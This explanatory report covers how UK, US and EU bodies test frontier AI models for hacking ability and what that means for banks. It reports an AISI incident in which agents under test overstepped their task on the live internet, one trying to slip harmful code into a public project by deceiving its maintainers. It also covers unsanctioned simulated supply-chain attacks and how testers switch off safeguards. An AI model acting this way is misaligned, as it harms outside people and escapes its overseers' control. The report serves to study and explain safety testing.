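# Government cybersecurity testing of frontier AI models and its use by financial firms

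## What is government cyber testing of AI models?

In government cyber testing of AI models, public bodies measure how well frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Two bodies do most of this testing: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute. Their staff place a model in an artificial computer environment, instruct it to attack, and record how far it gets. Often this is a pre-deployment test, done before the developer releases the model. AISI tracks the pace of progress to help governments prepare, as it explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also works with agencies that publish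 advice for businesses, such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security.

### April 2026

In April 2026, financial authorities in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom met with banks to discuss Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic had announced the model on April 7 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that over a few weeks the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. To let defenders fix flaws before comparable models spread, Anthropic gave access to eleven named partners, of which JPMorgan Chase was the only bank, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On October 6 it widened access with a three-tier programme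 through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use its most capable models.

On the day of the April announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest US banks to the Treasury in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) reports that they included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase could not attend, which a source also confirmed to Reuters for *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (Azhar, Méndez and Thomas, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources for the guest list, but Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, discussed the meeting on television. Officials raised no specific threat. They encouraged the banks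 to run Mythos against their own systems to find weaknesses before attackers did, and several banks besides JPMorgan were soon doing so, according to Insurance Journal's *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

AISI had also tested the model, with early access from Anthropic, and published its findings on April 13, six days after the Treasury meeting. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to carry out an attack on one of AISI's simulated company networks from start to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the same would hold for well-defended networks, because the simulation had no defenders. That same week, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, spoke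 of a model that might "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. He added that regulators still had to work out how far the model could find and exploit weaknesses, a question AISI had partly answered for small, weakly defended networks.

The UK's financial authorities meet with financial firms and the NCSC in a standing forum, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG). James (2026), for Reuters, and Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) both report that it discussed the new models on April 22. The co-chairs, the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance, then declared the sector "prepared", which was the sector's judgement of itself. AISI had tested a model against an invented company, so the result did not measure any bank's readiness.

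### How a break-in works

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, a system or a process that an attacker can use to gain unauthorised access. It may come from a flaw in a security control, an insecure feature or a user's mistake, as the UK government's Central Digital and Data Office explains in *Implementing a vulnerability management process*. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability to gain unauthorised access or control. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee a working exploit, because some vulnerabilities are very hard to exploit. A patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about, so it has no patch.

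Anthropic gives the example of FFmpeg, a video-processing program that much other software relies on. One line of its code had contained a flaw for 16 years, and automated testing tools had run that line five million times without catching it. The flaw was a zero-day when Mythos Preview found it. Once the maintainers issued a patch, it became a known vulnerability that affects only machines without the update.

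Many owners do not patch known vulnerabilities promptly. NCSC New Zealand's *Whakataunga 5 Judgement 5* cites an international analysis, to which the agency contributed, which found that attackers still succeed with vulnerabilities up to two years after their public disclosure. An attacker therefore rarely needs a zero-day. AI also shortens the time between the publication of a flaw and its first use by attackers, and NCSC New Zealand warns that this leaves organisations less time to patch.

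A vulnerability is also only one part of a break-in. An attacker targeting an insurer, for example, first needs a way in, perhaps through an unpatched server that faces the internet, or perhaps with an employee's stolen password, which requires no software flaw. From the first machine, he explores the network and collects more account names and passwords, ideally an administrator's. He uses these to move to other machines, which specialists call lateral movement. Finally, he copies the customer files, or locks the claims system and demands money. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists stages like these under headings such as credential access, lateral movement, exfiltration (stealing data) and impact.

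The middle of this sequence is often easier than the start, because firms have spent heavily on keeping attackers out of their networks. Grooten (2018), in *NCSC gives important advice on lateral movement*, compared the inside of many networks to an open-plan office. The full sequence is hard for an AI model because it is long. A model that is excellent at spotting a bug in a page of code may still lose track of an operation that takes dozens of steps across many machines.

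### Capability, propensity, safeguards and uplift

People who ask whether a model is "dangerous" in cybersecurity may mean any of four things, and evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

AISI's April report is about capability, which is what a model can do when someone directs it to attack and gives it the means. The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access.

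Propensity is what a model does without being asked. AISI observed this by accident during a cyber test that it disclosed in August 2026. It had given AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) access to the internet, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they took sustained action against real people that was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter internet controls and live monitoring that AISI put in place before it resumed most of its work. The episode shows that such behaviour occurs, but not how often it would occur in a bank's own use of a model, where the instructions and tools would be different.

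Safeguards are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and access rules that limit what users can get out of a model. Testers can measure them separately from capability. OpenAI tested its own GPT models with its own set of attempts to trick them into giving forbidden cyber help. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusal rates do not measure capability, because a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it for someone who gets past the refusal.

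Attacker uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the tools already available. Suppose a criminal group breaks into 3 of 20 target firms with its usual tools and into 4 of 20 with a model's help. The uplift is one additional firm in 20, regardless of how well the model performs alone. Beginners may gain far more than experts from the same model. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that they do, because an agent can now write and run scripts on demand for people who could not have done so unaided, although installing the agent still puts some people off.

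Government cyber reports deal mostly with capability. Among AISI's recent publications, which include a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, only the incident report concerns what agents did unprompted. This is probably because capability is easier to measure. Testers need a model, a computer and a scoring rule, whereas a study of uplift, meaning how much a model helps human attackers, needs groups of attackers with and without the model. Even AISI's most ambitious test so far, from December 2026, did not measure uplift, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) points out.

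### From conversations to simulated networks

AISI has measured cyber capability since 2023 and has had to replace its tests as models became too capable for them. It began with chat-based probing, in which testers ask a model questions and judge its replies. This tests a model's knowledge, but a model that can describe an attack well may still be unable to carry it out.

AISI next adopted capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles with a hidden string, the flag, that the model can retrieve only by exploiting a weakness. For example, a mock library website might be meant to show each reader only her own loans, but a mistake in its code exposes everyone's, and one fictional reader's record contains the flag "copper-heron-41". The model passes only if it submits that string, however well it describes the website's defects. Much of the appeal of these tasks is that the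 scoring is hard to dispute. AISI sorts its puzzles by difficulty from beginner to expert, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025.

A puzzle tests one skill, but a real intrusion requires many in sequence. Testers therefore use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can attempt a multi-step attack and have its progress scored. A simple range might consist of a receptionist's computer, a file server and a payroll database. The model starts on the receptionist's computer and must find a password, use it to enter the file server, find out there how to reach the payroll database, and read one salary. If it enters the file server and then stalls, it has completed two of the four steps. AISI's range The Last Ones, which Mythos Preview finished in April, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

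Two further choices by the testers affect every score. One is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. Two teams testing the same model on the toy network would publish different results if one harness let the model keep a file of notes and the other showed it only the last few pages of its own work. Without notes, the model loses the password it found an hour ago and has to start again.

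The token budget is the amount of text a model may read and write in one run, counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a budget of one million tokens might use 900,000 on a wrong guess about the library website and run out just before reaching the flag, though it would have passed with two million. A failure therefore means only that the model did not succeed within its budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, so AISI expects that it would have done better with more tokens.

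When AISI published its April results, it already expected that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. On December 1, 2026, it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports AISI's view that the result is "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, on the test's lack of evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Both views can be right, because a better harness or a bigger budget would raise the score,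 while a human team watching the network, which Zero Energy lacked, would presumably lower it.

### Why finance is exposed

American Banker describes US banks' systems as a blend of state-of-the-art tools and decades-old code. Mythos Preview made some of its most striking finds in old code, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for exceptional security. Old systems are also awkward to patch, because the people who wrote them may have retired and a change in one place can break something in another.

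Many banks also depend on the same few cloud companies and the same software, so a single flaw can expose many of them at once. *When machines attack* (2026), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, warns that if banks come to rely on one AI developer's model for their defence, the effects of a disruption at that developer, or of a decision to withdraw access, could spread across firms and countries.

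A bank that suspects an intruder cannot disconnect its network as easily as a small manufacturer, which might lose only a day's work. If a bank disconnects for a day, people cannot pay for food and other banks do not receive the money it owes them. This is why the Bank of England (2026) says resilience must extend beyond individual firms to the whole system, and why UK regulators expect firms to recover quickly as well as keep attackers out. The need to keep running also slows patching, because staff have to find a time when a payment system can safely restart.

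Government tests are not specific to banks. AISI's ranges imitate company networks in general, and Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples concerned a financial institution. The closest was a set of browser flaws that could let a hacker's website read data from another site the victim had open, such as her bank's.

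## Who runs the tests, and on what terms?

AISI and CAISI obtain unreleased models by agreement with the handful of companies that build them. Those agreements determine how early the testers see a model, how long they keep it and how much they publish. No British or US law requires a developer to submit a model for testing, and neither body can forbid a release. The US government also has stronger powers, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used one of them to force models offline.

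### The UK AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the UK government later renamed it. Its founding paper, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the research job of building up evidence on the risks of advanced AI, informing policy in Britain and abroad, and supplying technical tools for governance and regulation. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it advertises "priority access to top models" to recruits.

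Developers give that access voluntarily. By February 2024, AISI had begun testing models before their release, and it has since added partners. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". It signed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December, and on May 5, 2026, it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

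A developer has reasons to agree to testing. AISI shares its findings, so the company can strengthen its safeguards before release, and AISI's testers have experience with rival models. But a company could decline, or send the model only a week before launch, leaving little time to test it and even less to change it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a legal briefing from the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still judge the British arrangement more institutionalised than the American one.

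Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI, unlike a regulator, does not approve or ban models. If its testers found that a model could break into a bank unaided, they could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish the result, but they could not delay the launch. In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided to hold back Mythos Preview, before AISI had published anything about it. AISI sets no pass mark, so a model that goes on sale after AISI has tested it has not passed a government inspection.

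AISI does some of its cyber work with the NCSC. In September 2025 the two bodies looked at whether the software industry's practice of reporting bugs privately to the maker could also work for weaknesses in AI safeguards. In spring 2026 AISI published joint work on how defenders can use advanced AI to stay ahead of attackers. Later that year, after a test went wrong, the NCSC helped AISI rebuild its security.

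### Agents on the live internet

Cyber testers want to know the most a model can do, so AISI removes obstacles that an ordinary customer would face. Developers let AISI switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking requests. Until July 2026, AISI also gave agents open internet access in its cyber tests.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the episode in which agents under test acted against real people. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. In 10 of those runs, an agent went beyond its task on the live internet, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and to deceive the people who maintain it, one of whom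 refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

By these numbers Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. Faulty test instructions also contributed, because in a number of runs they wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the permitted scope. In some runs, however, the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly and overstepped anyway. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world rather than a fictional scenario.

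AISI had opened the internet connection on purpose, and no agent tried to break into AISI's own systems, so none of this was an escape. The failure was in supervision, because AISI did not monitor the test itself as it ran. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25, and nobody noticed until July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI conceded that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

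During the pause in its highest-risk cyber evaluations, AISI tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. On October 1 it wrote that it had completed the first phase of this work and could now resume most of its evaluation activity. Some of its other work on cyber risk had continued during the pause. On September 28 it published a study that found that, in simulation, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. On October 23 it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did in July.

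Developers can also stop the testing, as Anthropic did that summer. On July 30, it disclosed that its models had reached outside systems during tests in a misconfigured third-party environment. It then suspended external cyber evaluations of its pre-release models for several weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, and resumed them by August 31. Anthropic had good reason to suspend the tests, but its decision meant that for part of August outside testers had no new Anthropic model to examine for hacking ability.

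### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden. The Trump administration renamed it, and many expected it to turn from safety towards speeding up American AI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* recounts that it nevertheless kept testing. In spring 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the director's job after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him.

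The institute made its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. They gave it access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, quotes this wording and identifies two weaknesses: the agreements did not provide for public reporting on the testing, and they did not include every frontier developer. In April 2024, the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly and share access. They published joint pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and of OpenAI's o1 in December.

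On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says they let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the Commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, and a spokesperson told Axios that these continued under updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda usually record what two parties intend to do and are seldom enforceable in court. CAISI then had arrangements with five developers, not including Meta, which Eastern Eye lists among the companies that work with AISI.

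By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The total covers work done before and after release, and NIST did not say how many of the evaluations concerned hacking. The total also does not measure the quality of the tests, since a quick check and a month's work each count as one.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, for the same reason that AISI asks for them. Specialists from other parts of government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

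The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Testers there can presumably use attack methods, or imitate systems, that the government keeps secret, which could make the tests more realistic than any that AISI can publish. Classification also makes the results unlikely to reach a bank's security team unless officials choose to pass them on.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the AI industry's main government contact for testing. Four weeks after the May announcement, President Donald Trump signed an order that gave a different agency the most important decision about dangerous cyber capability.

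### What section 3 of the June order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was signed on June 2, 2026. It deals with AI and cybersecurity, and its section 3 covers unreleased models.

Under Section 3, the Treasury secretary, the secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the secretary of Homeland Security had 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified method of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The secretary of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence from communications, and the secretary of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks.

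The Commerce secretary has only a right to be consulted, through the director of NIST. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, notes that even this was added late, since a draft from May left Commerce out. Section 3 does not name CAISI.

The order requires officials to develop and maintain a classified, standard process for measuring how capable a model is at advanced cyber work. They must also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't give a number for the threshold or describe the test tasks. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

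There are sensible reasons for the secrecy. Developers can train on test tasks once they are public, by accident or on purpose, and a published threshold would show foreign governments what the NSA considers dangerous. But the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is too high, too low or out of date.

**The designation.** The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and officials from the Department of War. Commerce is not on this shorter list. The phrase "such a determination" could mean the threshold alone or also the decision on each model. Levi and colleagues take it to include the designation of models, which fits the next part of the section, where developers ask the government whether a particular model qualifies.

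**The access window.** Under the voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one, a distinction that is easy to miss. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026), for example, describes the period as running up to public release.

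Suppose a developer plans to give its new model to twelve chosen companies on May 1 and to everyone else on July 1. The government's window opens on April 1 at the earliest and closes when the twelve companies get the model. The date of the public launch does not affect the window. If the developer released the model directly to the public instead, the wording would not clearly give the government any window.

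Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and BGR reports that some industry officials had wanted 14. The Congressional Research Service warns that a review may be too short to find the risks. This is a particular problem for cyber tests, because it takes time to build a good harness and complete long runs.

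To get access, the government must meet conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use of the model and nondisclosure. A developer will want all of them, since a stolen frontier model would be very valuable to a rival or a foreign state. The nondisclosure terms may also limit what officials can tell a bank about their findings.

The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access to a covered model. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order suggests who might benefit, because it directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. In April, Anthropic had chosen its own partners for Mythos Preview. Under the order,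 a small bank can at least cite a policy when asking for access, though it has no right to be chosen.

The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises the government to require a licence, preclearance or a permit before a company develops, publishes, releases or distributes a model. Some officials had earlier spoken of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before they go on sale in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) notes that both the May draft and the signed order rule that out.

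A developer can therefore stay out of the framework without penalty, but Levi and colleagues expect that it could then be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources and being chosen as a trusted partner. *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by another law firm, Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how much lasting infrastructure it creates, above all the NSA's benchmarks and the review before release.

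### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The denial of licensing power applies only to "this section". A later clause says the order does not impair powers that other laws give government departments. Within about two weeks, one department used such a power.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers export controls, the rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, the bureau sent Anthropic a directive in mid-June 2026 that forced it to take its two top models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. An export rule can have this effect because a developer serves an online model to customers in many countries and to foreigners at home, and probably cannot separate them from other users at short notice.

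The Congressional Research Service's July briefing refers to the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so it is fairly certain that the government compelled a suspension. The briefing mentions only one model, and the claims that there were two and that the government used an export directive rest on press reporting. The reasons for the suspension are even less clear. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and what justified the restrictions on Anthropic.

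At the end of June, according to 高, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials had to approve access case by case. This went beyond section 3, under which the developer and the government choose partners together. It also happened a month before the framework was due.

The two cases cast doubt on whether the tests are really voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Yicai that the White House was in effect running a system of soft compliance. In her view, a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. That seems right about release, since a developer can keep its model out of the NSA's tests but cannot count on being allowed to sell the model afterwards.

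This could make developers either more or less willing to join the framework. A developer might join because it would rather spend a month in talks with the NSA than receive a directive after launch. But joining also gives officials evidence they could use against its model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress examine how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' willingness to comply.

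The episode also matters to AISI because it is a foreign body under US export law. A sufficiently broad directive could in principle cut off its access to American models, whatever the developer had agreed with the UK government. Any interruption in this case was evidently brief, since AISI was running Mythos 5 in late July. A bank that had built its search for software flaws around either Claude model would have lost the tool in mid-June through no act of its own or of Anthropic's, the kind of withdrawal the Financial Stability Institute warns about.

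### The August framework

A White House official said on Monday, August 3 that the voluntary framework had been completed by its deadline but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is not classified, but the White House chose not to publish it. The Next Web quotes an official who saw no need to broadcast a document merely because it was unclassified. The benchmarks and the threshold are classified.

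OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the briefing that these companies and Meta had not seen the details. Both can be true if officials changed the text after receiving the comments. More than ten companies then went to the White House on August 4. 高 writes that after that meeting it was still unclear whether the text was final, and participants were discussing whether they needed to meet again.

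Semafor expected the framework to largely formalize the evaluations CAISI was already doing. It also saw a difficulty for companies that were not part of the discussions, which would have to decide whether to join without having read the terms.

The best-attested detail of the policy is an exemption for open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download and run. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three people familiar with the policy who described the exemption. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, which carries a Bloomberg report, says that officials told companies about it at the August 4 meeting. Two people who knew of the discussions told Yicai the same, but said the exemption held for now. All these sources are anonymous and some may be the same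 people, but three news organisations agree, so the exemption is probably real.

There is a practical case for leaving open-weight models out of the framework, which works by briefly delaying a model's release and choosing who gets it first. That suits a company like OpenAI, which runs its models on its own servers and can decide who logs in. Chinese developers of open-weight models have little reason to show them to the NSA. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, also said at a conference in Las Vegas that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He argued that rigid rules would be obsolete within 48 hours of being finished.

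The case against it is that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In July AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber performance of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the NSA designated a closed model in March and the gap stayed the same, an open model of similar skill could be available for anyone to download by October. The framework would not cover it, and no one could recall it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for mandatory reviews of open and closed models alike, though he has a commercial interest in the question because his company competes with cheap open models.

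Under the exemption, governments lose the chance to test open-weight models before release, but they can still download and test them afterwards without anyone's permission. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3, in July and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capabilities.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a different model, an independent body that would give companies a significant say over safety reviews. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the US securities industry polices its brokers, so banks would find the arrangement familiar. In August it was unclear whether the proposal was part of the work on the order or a separate effort.

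CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished more than a month after it was completed.

### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

At the end of September, technology executives signed an accord at the White House committing their companies to police themselves. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). A moral commitment gives neither CAISI nor the NSA a new right to see a model, and it does not affect the 30-day window.

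On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call super intelligence. In August the White House had not put any one person or department in charge of AI oversight, and Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading the work together. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now heads the task force, and he leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) lists nobody from the Treasury or Commerce among the leaders, although the June order gave those departments a part in the framework.

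Clayton's appointment moves AI policy closer to the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. He also knows finance, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He helped establish the cybersecurity practice at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026).

The task force must review how federal agencies learn of AI-related breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards), and recommend how the government could respond better, including with powers it already has. The mention of existing powers is notable after June's export directive. The task force must also report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the role the federal government should play in overseeing it. That deadline falls around the start of February 2027, so section 3 was still the basis of the American arrangement at the end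 of 2026.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places legally binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with large penalties for violations. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, and does so through its AI Office.

The AI Office's powers go well beyond those of AISI or CAISI. Under Article 92 of the Act, the office can evaluate a model when a developer's documents are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code. A company that fails to give access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the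 European market.

These are powers to investigate, not a requirement to test every new model before launch. The EU relies more on its code of practice for general-purpose models for regular outside testing. Under the code, developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but it does not specify what that means in practice. An evaluator might get a week with the public version or a month with the safeguards off, and as AISI's work shows, these conditions could produce very different scores for the same model.

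The AI Office also needs people and equipment to use its powers well, and AISI took years to assemble its technical staff and cyber ranges. At the end of August, four weeks after the enforcement powers took effect, CNA reported that EU regulators were in talks with Anthropic and OpenAI.

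## How are single hacking skills tested and scored?

AISI tests single skills with its "narrow cyber suite". AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the suite as 96 self-contained tasks. In a reverse-engineering task, the model has to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Other tasks involve cryptography, faulty websites or finding unknown bugs. AISI now usually gives a model five attempts at each task, so a score on the full suite can be based on 480 runs.

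### One run from start to finish

AISI needs access to a new model before it can set it the puzzle of the mock library website. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A score applies only to the checkpoint tested, and the model's name does not identify that checkpoint. For example, some time after its April report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. The newer checkpoint finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, while the older one had finished it in 3 of 10.

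The developer then switches off its filters for the testers. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes, using a test of the same name. University researchers designed the test, with feedback, model access and some help running experiments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's filters blocked GPT-5.5 before its first action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest the model made no progress towards an exploit. With the filters off, it produced 120 working exploits.

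Models still refuse some requests without filters, because they also learn to do so during training. GPT-5.4, run this way, declined to continue with 36 of the ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons. AISI met occasional refusals from DeepSeek V4-Pro, mainly on reverse engineering, and got past them by trying again. If nobody notices a refusal, it counts as a failure in the score.

Next, the harness gives the model its instructions. The model replies with a command, the harness runs it on a test machine and returns the output, and the model chooses its next step. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives every model the same six tools. They fetch the instructions, run commands, list files, read files, write files, and submit work for grading.

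AISI uses a simple harness for its narrow suite, which makes models easier to compare but lowers their scores. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points after staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around it. With the improved harness, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

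A run ends when the model submits the flag, gives up or reaches its limit. AISI limits tokens, Wang and colleagues allow two hours per task, and Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns, each consisting of one round of thinking and one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley object to time limits because a model scores worse when its provider's servers are slow. Token limits have a similar flaw, since some of the models they tested write about three times as much per turn as others. The limit also matters more for some models than for others. When Wang and colleagues extended the time to six hours, Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well past two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, levelled off at about 15 exploits within the first half hour.

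A model may fail a puzzle on one attempt and solve it on the next, so testers repeat the run. AISI reports the average success rate over its attempts. Lee and Brumley make three attempts and count a bug as solved if any of them succeeds. A model that succeeds one time in three would score 33% by AISI's method, but its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. The average better predicts the result of a single attempt, while the best of three is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve.

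A program scores a puzzle by comparing the submitted string with the flag. ExploitGym uses a new flag for every run, so a model cannot have memorised it.

The harness also keeps a transcript of everything the model wrote and did, which testers read to find out why a run ended. In ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 produced 7 exploits and the older Opus 4.6 produced 15. The transcripts showed that the newer model often stopped early because it had decided that the bug could not be exploited, so its lower score may reflect giving up sooner rather than having less skill. Lee and Brumley also run an automatic audit of every transcript for refusals and signs of cheating, such as attempts to touch protected files, and then check some transcripts by hand.

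### AISI's four levels of difficulty

AISI sorts its puzzles by the experience a person would need to solve them. The task counts below are for a 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare models with older ones. The runs and token limits are those AISI used for the results it published in April 2026.

| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks in the subset | Runs and token limit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
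| Technical non-expert | A technical background, little cybersecurity | 18 | 5 runs (10 for older models), 2.5 million |
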